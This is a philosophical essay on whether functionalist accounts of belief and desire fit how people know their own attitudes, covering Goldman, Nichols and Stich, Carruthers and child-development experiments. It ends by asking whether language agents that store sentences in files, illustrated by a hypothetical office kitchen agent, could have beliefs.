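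Other philosophers have been more confident. Paul Churchland, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, held that one can reconstruct a rich network of common-sense laws from people's everyday explanations and predictions of each other's behaviour. His support is awkward for a functionalist, because he thought the network might be so badly mistaken that there are no beliefs or desires at all. Anthony Appiah, a functionalist, claims in *A theory of the mind* that we can state enough truths about the causal roles of mental states, without empirical research, to distinguish the states from one another. Schiffer doubted that we can do this, and the obvious way to convince him would be to state those truths.

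The best reply is probably that the laws can be idealised. Real gases obey Boyle's law only approximately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that functionalists draw this comparison against critics who regard the principles of folk psychology as norms of good reasoning. The comparison also works against Schiffer, up to a point. A law about belief may have exceptions, and functionalists can explain these by citing Anna's other beliefs, since the Ramsey technique lets them define all these states together. They can also use different laws for different beliefs, with perceptual laws for beliefs about foxes and laws of testimony and inference for beliefs about capitals and primes. But idealisation only excuses inaccuracy, and Schiffer's complaint is that the laws are missing. A few schematic rules are plausible, but nobody has yet written out a set rich enough to distinguish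 every belief from every other.

### Beliefs about one's own thirst

A schematic role has to cover beliefs about mental states as well as beliefs about foxes. Bealer argued in 1997 that functional definitions go wrong with beliefs about mental states. Suppose the theory includes the rule that thirst tends to make a person believe that she is thirsty. Thirst appears in this rule twice, once as a cause and once in the content of the belief, and a functionalist has to decide how to treat the second occurrence.

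If she keeps it, her definition of thirst contains the word "thirsty" and is circular. If she replaces it with the same variable as the first, the belief becomes a belief that one has x₁. In Anna, x₁ is the neural state N, so according to the theory, she believes that she has N. But Anna may believe that she is thirsty without having any opinion about N or any other neural state.

Replacing the whole phrase "the belief that one is thirsty" with a single variable would remove the last mental word, but the variable wouldn't show the belief's content, so the schematic rules would no longer apply to it. Every belief about one's own mind would then need its own variable, and the list would again be endless.

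The encyclopedia mentions a different reply from Shoemaker, McCullagh and Tooley. They hold that thirst is a second-order property, not N. They argue that this property can itself cause Anna's belief, so that the belief is about thirst and not N, and that one can state the conditions for this without circularity. Bealer was not persuaded. They disagree partly about whether second-order properties cause anything, given that N already seems sufficient to produce whatever thirst produces.

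Functionalists who follow Field may have an easier answer. They can say that N causes the inner sentence "I am thirsty" and describe the sentence by its form, without mentioning its content in the definition. Lewis could then accept that the sentence is about N, since people had beliefs about H₂O long before they had heard of hydrogen. But the functionalist would still have to explain why the inner word refers to thirst without presupposing the concept of thirst.

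### Putnam and the stone

By 1988 Putnam had turned against the kind of functionalism he helped invent. In *Representation and Reality* he argued, as Edward Elliott explains in *Of Mice and Madmen*, that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. If so, having the right machine table can't distinguish a mind from a stone.

To illustrate the argument, suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B. Over four minutes, a stone warming in the sun passes through four physical conditions, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the stone goes from A to B, back to A and then to B again, just as the machine does. With a longer list of conditions and a different grouping, the same stone could match a much more complicated machine.

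Chalmers replied that a machine table also describes what the machine would do in other circumstances, whereas Putnam's grouping takes account only of what actually happens to the stone. But he found that a system with little more than a clock and a dial could meet even this stricter requirement if the machine has no inputs and its states have no parts. His combinatorial-state automata, whose states have parts, are much harder for a stone to realise. To realise the example with twenty parts, the stone would need twenty separate regions, each changing as its rule requires for all 1,048,576 combinations of values, though only four of them occur in the four minutes. Grouping the stone's conditions afterwards can't produce this behaviour. Elliott also thinks Putnam's problem seems to disappear once a theory includes complicated causal relations between mental states.

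In his book, Putnam also worries about whether different people could ever be in the same functional state. In an earlier example from Block and Fodor, you are most likely to say "damn" when you stub your toe and I am most likely to say "darn", so our pains correspond to different table states and are not pains of the same type. The difference spreads to other states because a table state depends on which states can follow it. If two machines differ anywhere, and each can get from any of its states to any other, they have no states in common.

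### Lewis's typical roles and Elliott's mice

Lewis avoided this result by defining roles in terms of typical causes and effects. On his account, a state plays the role of pain in a population if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of pain when members of the population are in it. Someone who says "darn" can then be in pain like everyone else, and so can a paralysed man who never winces. Elliott argues that allowing such exceptions creates a surprising problem.

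He imagines six mice with five neurons each. Mice 1, 2 and 3 have mostly type a neurons and behave in an a-like way. Mice 4, 5 and 6 have mostly type b neurons and behave in a b-like way. A simple theory of mouse psychology contains two mental states, Mₐ and M_b, which typically cause a-like and b-like behaviour respectively. The obvious interpretation puts mice 1, 2 and 3 in Mₐ and the others in M_b. But suppose the theory allows at most one exception for each state. Then we could equally put mice 1, 2 and 6 in Mₐ and mice 3, 4 and 5 in M_b, and treat mice 6 and 3 as the exceptions.

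Sixteen interpretations pass this test, since we may move at most one of the first three mice and at most one of the last three. Each mouse is on the unexpected side in four of them. If all sixteen interpretations fit equally well, there is no fact about which state any of the mice is in.

Human populations are much larger, and Lewis even included possible people who are sufficiently similar to actual ones. Moving one person from one group to another would not change what is typical. Elliott concludes that, on Lewis's recipe as it stands, anyone could count as having any coherent set of beliefs and desires. Each mental state has a distinct role, but it is indeterminate which physical state fills that role. This problem differs from Stalnaker's puzzle about Mary and her cello, in which different beliefs and desires seemed to fit the same behaviour.

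Elliott doesn't regard this as a reason to give up functionalism, and he considers two ways to repair the recipe. The first is to prefer interpretations with fewer exceptions. This selects the obvious interpretation for the mice, but it also implies that the paralysed man isn't in pain, because an interpretation that leaves him out has one fewer exception. The second is to prefer interpretations that pick out more natural physical states. "Having mostly a-type neurons" is a more natural state than "being like mouse 1, 2 or 6". But human brains vary, and injury can lead a region that normally processes one sense to take over another, so the natural grouping may leave out some people who clearly have the mental state. It is also hard to say what makes a state natural without relying on what seems natural to us.

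A compromise between the two preferences would avoid the worst results of each, though it would still need an account of naturalness. Elliott thinks another option is worth exploring: defining roles by what states have the function of doing instead of what they usually do. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and the paralysed man's state could likewise have the function of making him wince. This would explain, without counting exceptions, why he is in pain. But natural selection, the most familiar source of biological functions, can't have favoured each of endlessly many beliefs separately, and most of them have never occurred to anyone. The functions of beliefs would therefore have to follow from a general rule too.

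## How people might recognise their attitudes without consulting a functional role

Even if functional roles define beliefs and desires, Anna may find out what she believes and wants without consulting those roles. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of how she might do this. Each account has to explain how she knows both the type of her attitude and its content, and most explain one much better than the other.

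### Adding feelings to the functionalist entry

A functionalist can keep the functional role in Anna's entry for "thirst" and let her recognise thirst by how it feels. In 1993 Goldman considered a modified functionalist model of this kind, which used phenomenal properties (what it is like to be in a state), but he thought the earlier problems would reappear.

We can see why by asking how Anna connected the feeling with the role. If she learned the connection from her own case, she must have noticed that lack of water caused a state with this feeling, and that the state made her drink. She needed causal information that people often lack, according to Goldman's first two arguments. She also had to identify the belief that worked together with the feeling, so the combinatorial explosion could occur while she was learning instead of when she makes the judgement.

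That would still be an improvement, because a learner has years to make the connection, while a speaker has only a second or so. A child also doesn't have to learn the connection alone. When a two-year-old has been running about in the sun and grabs at a cup, her father can see the cause and effect of her thirst, and he tells her that she is thirsty. He relies on the functional role, and she attaches the word to whatever she is feeling. This account is plausible for thirst, which has visible signs and a strong feeling, but less plausible for the belief about Canberra, since nothing the child does shows her father that she believes it rather than just wondering about it.

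The modified model also doesn't account for the content of beliefs. If all beliefs share one feeling, that feeling can't help Anna tell her belief about Canberra from her belief about the water.

### Whether a belief feels like anything

Goldman's own proposal at the time did not rely on functional roles. In *Consciousness, folk psychology, and cognitive science*, he argued that the most promising scientific model of how people classify their own mental states uses phenomenal properties. His reason, which the philosophers Nichols and Stich quote in *Reading One's Own Mind*, was that the properties a person detects must be intrinsic and categorical. That excludes functional roles, which consist of relations to other things and tendencies that may not yet have shown themselves. He thought feelings were the best candidates for intrinsic, categorical properties.

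Goldman was most confident about sensations such as headaches and itches. He called it an open question whether the proposal also covers attitudes, but pointed out that doubt, surprise and disappointment are attitudes and that each seems to feel a particular way. These examples suit his proposal better than a belief Anna has held since childhood, which doesn't come with a jolt as surprise does. Goldman can reply that she classifies the belief only when it becomes conscious, for instance when someone asks about Canberra. He can add that the conscious thought may come with a feeling of conviction, since people talk about feeling sure.

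Nichols and Stich distinguish two versions of the proposal. On the weaker one, the feeling reveals only the type of attitude. They reject this as a full account of self-knowledge because it explains at best how Anna can tell that a state with a certain content is a belief, and takes her knowledge of the content for granted. They are right, but a defender of the weaker version can add a separate account of content, as Pust's functionalist did.

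On the stronger version, feelings reveal contents too. Goldman borrows an example from Keith Gunderson. If Anna overhears Brown say that he is off to the bank, she may wonder whether he is going fishing or depositing money, but if she says it herself, she can hardly wonder which she means. Goldman takes this as evidence that different contents feel different. Nichols and Stich answer that the example shows only that people have *some* way of knowing what they mean. As far as they can tell, believing that 17 is prime feels no different from believing that 19 is, and neither feels like much at all.

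The stronger version also faces a problem like the one Block and Fodor raised for machine tables. Anna can think endlessly many things, and she could not learn a separate feeling for each. The feelings would have to be composed of simpler ones, as sentences are composed of words. An editorial note printed in the discussion of *How we know our minds* suggests where the parts might come from. Its writer argues that a belief that the cat is on the mat must at least be based on what it is like to experience cats and mats, and that otherwise nothing would make the belief mental. This idea is hard to extend to "prime" or "capital". And even if experience gives beliefs their content, Anna may not recognise the content by attending to the experience.

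### A duplicate without feelings

In his commentary on Goldman, Chalmers turned Goldman's own method against him. Goldman had used an imaginary being without feelings to argue that functional roles can't fully capture the concept of pain. Chalmers imagined Zombie Dave, a physical duplicate of himself who has no feelings at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Zombie Dave is conceivable, though he almost certainly could not exist in the actual world.
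2. He ascribes to himself exactly the states that Chalmers ascribes to himself. For example, he will tell you that he thinks Bob Dylan makes good music.
3. Feelings can't explain how he does this, because he has none.
4. Whatever mechanism explains it in him is also present in Chalmers.
5. So feelings are not the main mechanism by which Chalmers ascribes mental states to himself.

Chalmers also thinks Zombie Dave has beliefs. If someone tells him that a basketball game is about to start across town, he heads for the driveway, and the obvious explanation is that he wants to see the game and believes his car is in the driveway. But the argument doesn't depend on Zombie Dave having beliefs. If he has none, his reports of having them are false, and something other than feelings must still produce those reports.

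Goldman cannot easily reject the first step, because his objection to functionalism about sensations relies on a very similar case. Chalmers thinks the only principled way to reject the step is to say that functional organisation is part of what we mean by a feeling, which Goldman had denied.

I think many physicalists would say it is better to reply that what we can conceive does not settle what causes what. Suppose the feeling of thirst is the neural state N. Then the feeling causes whatever N causes, including the judgement "I am thirsty". We can imagine N without the feeling, but people could also once imagine water without hydrogen, and it did not follow that hydrogen had nothing to do with how water behaves. This reply preserves a causal role for feelings, but it gives their being feelings only a small role in the explanation. If a mechanism responds to N, we can explain how it works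 by describing N, and saying that N is also a feeling adds little.

Chalmers's argument also implies that pain plays no important part when he judges that he is in pain, since Zombie Dave says that he has pains too. Chalmers accepts this and is content to regard feelings as mostly having no effects. Anyone who finds it incredible that Anna's pain has so little to do with her saying "ouch, that hurts" will suspect that the argument contains a mistake.

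### Answering a question about the world

Some philosophers think that people find out what they believe without turning their attention inwards. Roche (2013), in *Self-Knowledge*, traces this approach to a remark by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things, such as armies and treaties, that you would consider if they asked whether there will be one.

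Robert Gordon turned this into a procedure he called an ascent routine. Suppose someone asks Anna whether she believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. She asks herself whether Canberra *is* the capital of Australia. She says that she believes it if her answer is yes, and that she doesn't if her answer is no or she has no answer.

The routine is well suited to the cases that functionalists have trouble explaining. Anna doesn't need to remember where she learned the fact or know what the belief would make her do. She doesn't have to work out the belief's content, because she takes it from the question and puts it into her answer. Nor does she have to detect that her state is a belief, because the routine is only for reporting beliefs.

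But this restriction is also the routine's main weakness. Goldman asks how the routine could work for hope. If someone asks Anna whether she hopes that her team won yesterday, she can't answer by asking herself whether it won, because she may hope that it did even if she is certain that it lost or has no idea. Gordon would have to find a different question about the world for each type of attitude. For the desire for a cookie, the question might be whether it would be good to have one, but people often want things they think are bad for them, and think exercise is good without wanting to do any. Roche nevertheless argues that a more complicated outward-looking account than Gordon's can cover desire and intention as well as belief.

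Nichols and Stich object that the routine also fails for open questions. If someone asks Anna what she is thinking about, the question gives her no content to reuse, so she has to supply it herself. Asking about armies or capital cities won't tell her what it is. The routine also doesn't explain how she can say how she worked out a sum in her head a moment after doing it.

Even for belief, the routine works only in the present tense. Bogdan, in *Why Self-Ascriptions Are Difficult and Develop Late*, argues that it can't produce "I falsely believed that…", and notes that Gordon recognised this. If Anna used to think that Sydney was the capital of Australia, asking herself now what the capital is will only give her the answer "Canberra". Gordon's other resource is imagination, which Anna might use to return to her earlier point of view, but she would need to know what that point of view was.

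### Copying what is already there

Nichols and Stich explain self-knowledge by a part of the mind they call the Monitoring Mechanism. They assume, as Fodor does, that to believe something is to have a representation of it in the belief box. When activated, the mechanism copies a representation from the belief box, places the copy inside the frame "I believe that …", and puts the result back in the belief box. If Anna believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, this process leads her to believe that she believes it. A similar process, with a different frame, operates on her desires, intentions and imaginings.

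Because the mechanism copies the representation, it doesn't have to find out what the representation is about. One rule covers every content Anna could think of, including the endless series of sums. Anna can also answer an open question, because the mechanism takes the content from her own thoughts and not from the person who asks. Copying works less well for perception. Nichols and Stich doubt that a description in words or symbols can capture everything in a visual experience, and they suggest that a separate, more complex mechanism produces beliefs about what one sees. They admit they have little idea how it would do so.

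It is harder to explain how the mechanism chooses the frame. It has to put "I believe that" around a copy from the belief box and "I want it to be the case that" around a copy from the desire box. It could go by location if the boxes were places in the brain, but Nichols and Stich say explicitly that they need not be. To put states in one box is just to say that they share a cluster of causal properties. So to tell which box a representation is in, the mechanism would apparently have to detect a functional property, which is what Goldman found mysterious in the first place.

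Nichols and Stich allow for several mechanisms, but a separate mechanism for each attitude would not solve this problem. A mechanism connected only to beliefs could use the same frame every time. Something must still connect it to Anna's beliefs and not to her desires, though, and whatever does so has to respond to some physical difference between them. Roche argues that any theory on which people detect their attitudes by an inner sense is committed to a claim about how the brain realises attitudes.

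Goldman accepted a commitment of this sort in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006), where he no longer relied on feelings to explain how people classify their attitudes. On his account, a recognition process identifies an attitude's type by responding to the state's neural properties. The person doesn't need to recognise the content, because she reuses it in the judgement about herself. His account of content is thus close to that of Nichols and Stich, and his account of type fills the gap in theirs, provided that beliefs have a distinctive neural property, which nobody has yet shown.

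Neither account settles what Anna means by "belief". Nichols and Stich think that the mechanism starts working early in life, well before a child has a mature theory of the mind, and that the theory later enables her to draw conclusions from "I believe that p". They are willing to grant that the young child's state doesn't have that content yet. On this view, the child would begin with a bare label, say "bel", which the mechanism attaches to certain states, and the label would come to mean *belief* as she learned what beliefs do. This would suit a functionalist very well, because the label would get its meaning from a functional role even though Anna could apply it without consulting that role.

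### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers denies that people have any such direct access to their beliefs and decisions. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argues that Anna understands herself with the same faculty she uses to understand other people. The faculty has more evidence in her own case, because it receives her perceptions, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech. It infers what she believes and wants from these, together with what she is doing and where she is. The process is fast and unconscious, so it seems to her that she knows her attitudes directly.

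If the words "shrimp tonight" run through Anna's head, she has a strong clue to the content of her attitude but a weaker clue to its type, since the same words could express an intention, a question or a memory of someone else's suggestion. To decide between these, she needs to know something about what normally leads to intentions and what follows from them. Carruthers's view is therefore the closest of these rivals to representational functionalism. Goldman's doubts about the missing information apply to it, though inner speech and imagery supply some information that he left out.

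Nichols and Stich attack a cruder version of the view, on which Anna can use only her behaviour and background knowledge. They compare it to the joke in which one behaviourist says to another, "You're fine. How am I?" They also cite experiments in which people report their thoughts accurately while doing almost nothing. In one, by Hamilton and Sanford, participants saw two letters, such as R and P, and had to say whether the letters were in alphabetical order. They reported running through part of the alphabet in their heads, and the more letters they said they had recalled, the longer they had taken to answer. These results count strongly against the cruder version. Carruthers can accept them, because someone who recites the alphabet silently has inner speech to interpret.

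Carruthers's best evidence is that adults make mistakes about themselves without noticing. Nisbett and Schachter gave people a placebo pill, told some of them that it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach, and then gave everyone electric shocks. Those who expected these symptoms tolerated stronger shocks, presumably because they blamed the pill for what they felt, but most denied that the information had made any difference.

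Nichols and Stich reply that these people were wrong about what caused their behaviour, not about which mental states they were in. That seems right, and it also gives Goldman some support. If people are poor at identifying the causes and effects of their own states but can still say what those states are, they probably don't identify the states by their causes and effects.

A 2005 Swedish experiment is harder to explain in this way. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. Many who missed a switch explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that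 only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

Participants seem to have reached these explanations by interpreting themselves, assuming that they must have chosen the photograph in hand for some reason. But the explanations don't show that they were wrong about a present attitude. The choice was already in the past, and they may well have liked the pleasant face they were now looking at. A mechanism that monitored only current attitudes would not have helped them detect the switch unless they remembered their earlier preference. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 and, for some of the choices, had an interviewer guide participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the switch in 80 per cent of cases. So they may have had the information all along and failed to use it, which would be odd if people could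 only interpret themselves from the outside.

### The candy box

Gopnik's evidence that young children misreport their own recent states comes largely from an experiment that she and Janet Astington published in 1988. They showed a child a candy box and then opened it to reveal pencils. They asked what another child, Nicky, would think was in the box, and what the child herself had thought was in it before they opened it. Between half and two-thirds of three-year-olds say they had thought there were pencils. Children who answered wrongly about Nicky also tended to answer wrongly about themselves.

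Gopnik infers that three-year-olds lack the concept of a false belief and therefore can't apply it to anyone. Even if she is right, the concept they lack may not be the concept of a functional role.

In the discussion of *How we know our minds*, Zelazo and Frye proposed that the child who says "pencils" is correctly reporting what is now in her mind, but hasn't grasped that her state is *about* a world that might be different. An ascent routine would produce the same error, because a child who answers the question of what she thought by considering what is in the box will always say "pencils".

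Nichols and Stich think the difficulty lies in memory. On their account, when the child first saw the box, her Monitoring Mechanism produced the right belief ("I believe there is candy in the box"), and she still has a trace of it. But her immature theory of mind, according to which people believe what is true, now produces a conflicting belief that she thought there were pencils. This belief usually overrides the trace, which is weak.

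The candy box alone would not justify their assumption that the trace is weak, but an experiment by German and Leslie supports it. A child hid a biscuit, someone moved it while the child was behind a screen, and the child looked for it in the wrong place. Some of the children then watched a video of their own search, and others watched one of another child in the same situation. Those who saw themselves were much more likely to say that they had been mistaken about where the biscuit was. If a faulty concept of belief were the only problem, both groups should have done equally badly. Norman Freeman and Hazel Lacohée similarly found that children attribute more false beliefs to their earlier selves when they have a memory aid.

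Memory aids weaken Gopnik's case, but they don't confirm all of Nichols and Stich's theory. A child who remembers thinking "the biscuit is there" might remember the biscuit's supposed location without remembering that she believed anything. Bogdan thinks that to ascribe a false belief to herself, a child has to understand that she was representing something, not merely recall what she represented. He concludes that children master such self-ascriptions later than the corresponding judgements about other people.

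In her reply to the 1993 commentaries, Gopnik counted a dozen that attributed the error to some limit on how children process information. This did not trouble her much, because each gave a different explanation. She can fairly ask her critics to agree on one, but their disagreement is not evidence that she is right. A child could also have both a weak memory and a weak concept of belief.

### Whether children understand themselves and others together

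If Anna applies a single theory to herself and to other people, one might expect children to become good at recognising their own mental states and other people's at about the same age. Nichols and Stich collect cases in which they don't. In one task, a child sees a picture of a turtle that looks as if it is on its back from one side of the table and on its feet from the other. Between 33 and 50 per cent of three-year-olds could say how it looked to someone sitting opposite. When Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter had children change seats and then asked how the turtle had looked to them from their first seat, 75 per cent answered correctly. Three-year-olds are also better at saying whether they themselves know what is in a box than whether another child does.

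Other evidence favours the expected parallel. In 2001, Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined the results of 178 studies of false belief and found that children did about equally well on questions about themselves and questions about others. But Bogdan cites estimates that children ascribe false beliefs to others between the ages of three and four and to themselves only between four and five. The results seem to depend a great deal on the task. "Self first" is a reasonable description of the turtle experiment but hardly of the candy box, so I doubt that the results establish any general order.

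In any case, a functionalist isn't committed to a strict parallel. A child can have one entry for "see" and still find it easier to remember how a turtle looked to her than to work out how it looks to someone else. The asymmetries reflect the information children have more than the concept they apply to it.

Two other results bear more directly on functional roles. Gopnik and her colleagues put an object in a drawer and let a child find out what it was by looking, being told or working it out from a clue. Three-year-olds knew what was in the drawer but were often wrong about how they knew. For instance, they said they had seen the object when someone had told them about it. Since children of this age can usually tell whether they know what is in a box, they seem able to recognise their knowledge without knowing what caused it. This is the same pattern as in Goldman's first argument, but in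 children too young to have forgotten much.

In the other experiment, Gopnik and Slaughter asked hungry children at a daycare centre whether they were hungry, let them eat as much as they wanted, and then asked whether they had been hungry before the snack. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the three-year-olds said they hadn't. They had just eaten, which is one of the most typical effects of hunger, but either they didn't use this information or they didn't know how to. The result is a problem for the idea that young children work out their states from causes and effects, though older children and adults may do so, as Anna did when she found the umbrella in her bag.

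The dispute also involves evidence from Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually causes learning difficulties. People with the syndrome have an average IQ of about 50, and even as adults they seem unable to make the kind of conceptual change that scientists make when they replace a theory. But children with the syndrome begin to explain people's actions in terms of beliefs and desires at about the usual age. Goldman takes this as strong evidence that children don't acquire their understanding of the mind by general theorising. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan later found that children with Williams syndrome did no better on tests of false belief than comparable children with other learning difficulties, so their understanding may be less complete than it first seemed. Either way, the evidence concerns how children acquire mental concepts, and even an innate concept could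 be the concept of a functional role.

Nichols and Stich also look for people who can recognise their own mental states but have trouble understanding other people's, or the reverse. They cite work by Russell Hurlburt, who gave people a device that beeped at random and asked them to report what was in their minds at that moment. The adults with Asperger syndrome, who often find other people's minds puzzling, all had some trouble with the task. One could not do it at all, but the others could describe their experiences. Of four patients with schizophrenia, one who had symptoms throughout could not do the task, and another could do it until his symptoms returned. In separate tests, patients who felt that someone else controlled their actions understood other people's beliefs quite well.

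This would be good evidence for a separate mechanism of self-knowledge if the groups were larger and the tests more alike. Roche raises the more general difficulty that people who lack direct access to a mental state may confabulate, sincerely reporting a plausible state without having detected it. Someone with a broken monitoring mechanism could then seem perfectly able to report her thoughts, and we might never identify her. Failing to find such people would therefore not show that nobody has a monitoring mechanism.

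### Reusing a content without understanding how it is fixed

The experiments mostly test whether people can tell a false belief from a true one, or a present state from a past one. Hardly any test how people know what their present thoughts are about. The case for reuse as an account of content therefore rests mainly on how much it can explain and how little it assumes.

If people recognised their attitudes by feelings, the feelings would have to vary with every possible content, and if they relied on an interpreter, it would have to work out the content of each attitude from clues. Reusing the attitude's own representation in the report avoids both problems. It also helps with Mary the cellist, who could not tell from the role inside her head whether she wants to annoy Fred or Twin Fred. If she copies the inner name from her desire into her report, then whatever makes the name refer to Fred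 in the desire will normally make it refer to Fred in the report, even if she has no idea what that is. Nichols and Stich take no position on the puzzle of how people can know contents that depend on the outside world, but they expect any solution to fit their theory.

Anna's desire for coffee sends her to the kettle, while the copy inside "I want coffee" may only make her say so. If a representation's content depended on what that one token does, the copy would not have the same content as the original. A functionalist who thinks that role fixes content can avoid this by saying that an inner word gets its content from how Anna uses it in general. The word for coffee then means the same in her desire, her belief about the pot and her report. Anna doesn't need to know how she uses the word, so even someone who accepts Schwarz's view of content can let her copy it.

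## What the objection implies for minds in artificial systems

Goldman's objection is about how Anna recognises her own beliefs and desires, but it is tempting to draw a conclusion about machines from it. Suppose an engineer builds a system with internal states that have just the causes and effects that beliefs have. Someone who accepts Goldman's objection might reason as follows:

1. People do not recognise their beliefs by their functional roles.
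2. So a state's functional role is not what makes it a belief.
3. So a machine can have states with the right roles and still have no beliefs.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only with the further premise that whatever makes a state a belief is also what people use to recognise it. The corresponding premise is false of water, which people can recognise without knowing that it is H₂O. The philosophers who first identified pain with a brain state defended their view in this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Anna can report a pain without consulting a brain scanner, but her pain may still be a neural state that a scanner could detect.

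Besides functionalism, the missing premise would also rule out the view that beliefs are biological states, because people don't recognise their beliefs by examining their neurons. Anyone who thinks only living brains have beliefs therefore can't use this premise against machines.

The opposite inference also fails. Even if Anna identifies her beliefs by matching them to stored descriptions of functional roles, a machine whose states fit those descriptions might have no beliefs. The descriptions could be wrong, just as a wrong description of fish once led people to count whales as fish.

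Goldman's objection weakens one argument for machine beliefs. An analytic functionalist can say that a machine whose states play the right roles has beliefs because that is what the word "belief" means. If Goldman is right about the ordinary concept, the functionalist needs another reason to say that the machine has beliefs.

### Beliefs picked out by how they feel

A better argument against machine beliefs starts from Goldman's own proposal, that people classify their mental states by how they feel:

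1. The ordinary concept of belief picks out a kind of state by what it is like to be in it.
2. A machine could be organised like a believer and feel nothing.
3. So a machine could be organised like a believer and have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Goldman left open whether his proposal covers attitudes, but other philosophers, including John Searle and Galen Strawson, have argued that attitudes have a felt character too.

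Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a word can refer to things that lack the feature people use to recognise when it applies. People learn to recognise water by how it looks and tastes, but steam is also water. If "belief" works this way, Anna uses the feeling to identify a kind of state, and a machine could be in that kind of state without the feeling.

This reply helps a functionalist only if the kind is a functional one. Anna's belief is presumably also a neural state of some type. If "belief" refers to that type, a silicon machine has no beliefs, just as XYZ is not water. But people ascribe beliefs to dogs without knowing anything about dogs' brains, which suggests that the word does not refer to a neural type. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers Martians who seem to have beliefs but whose psychology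 differs from ours. He thinks the word "belief" is not tied so closely to the human case that it would exclude them.

Max Black's objection to the early identity theorists does not rescue the argument. Black held that two terms with different meanings can denote one state only if they express different properties of it. On this view, if Anna's word "belief" doesn't express a functional role, it must express another property of her state, and a feeling is the obvious candidate. But the machine's state could lack that property and still be a belief, as the example of steam shows.

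The argument from feeling is much stronger for pain and thirst than for belief. A state that did everything pain does but didn't hurt would hardly be pain, because hurting is more than a sign by which we recognise it. But Anna still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia when she is in a dreamless sleep, although the belief then feels like nothing.

A defender of the argument could answer that a dormant belief is one that *would* feel a certain way if it became conscious. A machine that never feels anything would have no such states. This position is consistent, but it defines belief partly by what the state would cause, which is a functional role with a feeling among its effects. A functionalist can then ask why a belief must be able to cause that feeling, when a paralysed man can be in pain without wincing.

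Some of this disagreement may be about words. Chalmers thinks several notions are close to what we call belief, and that disputes over which is *really* belief are at least partly verbal. If one notion requires feeling and another doesn't, an unfeeling machine could have beliefs only in the second sense. That sense is enough for someone who wants to predict what the machine will do.

### What a stored sentence would have to do

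Some artificial systems keep what look like beliefs in readable files. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes systems of this kind, called language agents. When the agent has to decide what to do, a program passes stored sentences to a large language model, a network trained to predict text. Park and colleagues developed agents that record their observations, beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language. According to the paper, a stored sentence counts as a belief or a desire because of the role the agent's architecture gives it.

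Imagine an agent like this looks after the kitchen in Anna's office. It has a file of facts and a file of goals, which includes "There is milk in the fridge at nine." When the fridge sensor detects an empty carton, the agent writes "The milk is finished" in the facts file. The language model then reads both files and orders milk. Whether the agent believes the milk is finished depends on which version of functionalism we apply.

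For a content-exclusive functionalist, whether a stored sentence is a belief depends only on how the agent uses it, not on what the programmer called the file. A belief should enter the facts file through perception or inference, disappear when the evidence changes, and guide the agent towards whatever is in the goals file. We could test this by moving the sentence "There is milk in the fridge" from the facts file to the goals file. In the facts file, it should stop the agent from ordering milk, while in the goals file it should make the agent order some if there is none. If the agent treats the sentence the same way in both files, the sentence is neither a belief nor a desire.

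Passing this test settles the type of attitude but not its content, which must come from another theory, perhaps one that takes it from the meaning of the English words. But a programmer can easily separate what the words mean from what the sentence does. Suppose she makes the sensor write "Horses can fly" when the milk runs out, and adds a line of code that changes this to "The milk is finished" just before the model reads it. If English fixes the content, the agent orders milk because it believes that horses can fly. It is much more natural to say that the agent believes the milk is finished and has an odd way of writing this down. A causal theory of content gives this answer, since empty cartons cause the sentence.

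On a content-inclusive view, the sentence must do what a belief about the milk does. Ordering milk is not enough, because a fixed instruction to order milk whenever the sentence appears would have the same result. The agent should also warn a visitor who asks for a latte, and it shouldn't order milk if the office is about to close for a month. It is harder to settle how much more the sentence must do. If it had to have every effect of Anna's belief about the milk, the agent couldn't share that belief, but neither could Ben. Lewis and Shoemaker suggested that a state could be enough if it approximately fits the role, or fits a defining part of it. The encyclopedia's entry points out that it is hard to say how close the fit must be, or which part is the defining one.

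A schematic functionalist looks at how the agent deals with sentences in general, so no sentence is a belief because of its own connections alone. Suppose an agent has twenty facts and five goals, and a programmer has written a separate instruction for each of the hundred pairs. The agent might behave sensibly as long as nothing new happened, but a twenty-first fact would require five more instructions. A system that has the schematic role would need none. If we add the goal "There is paper in the printer" and the fact "Asking Ben gets paper into the printer", this second system should ask Ben. It should also order milk if its facts file contains "The milk is finished and the bread is stale".

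Not every belief needs a stored sentence, either. The kitchen agent might plan as if a carton of milk fits in the fridge, though neither file mentions this. Chalmers points out that a complete list of a system's beliefs may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests recording only active attitudes, or the most important ones.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many theories of belief and desire allow language agents to have both. A functionalism based on the platitudes of folk psychology implies this almost directly, since the designers meant the agents' stored sentences to behave as the platitudes describe. A psychofunctionalist may disagree, because the agents' internal workings are so unlike those of humans. The paper is right that functionalism gives no answer until someone specifies the functional role that a belief or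 desire must have. But a designer's intention doesn't guarantee that the sentences have the role she planned. If half of the sentences in the agent's file of facts have no effect on the language model's output, they are not guiding the agent's actions.

### How an engineer can find out

An engineer who wants to know what the kitchen agent believes can avoid much of the difficulty Goldman found in self-ascription. To find out what the sentence about the milk would lead to, she can copy the whole agent, delete the sentence from one copy and run both. Anna can't do this with her belief about Canberra. Chalmers thinks researchers have a head start on what he calls thought logging, a continuous record of an AI system's attitudes, because they know nearly everything about the system's computations, including what it would do in other conditions. He still expects the work to take decades.

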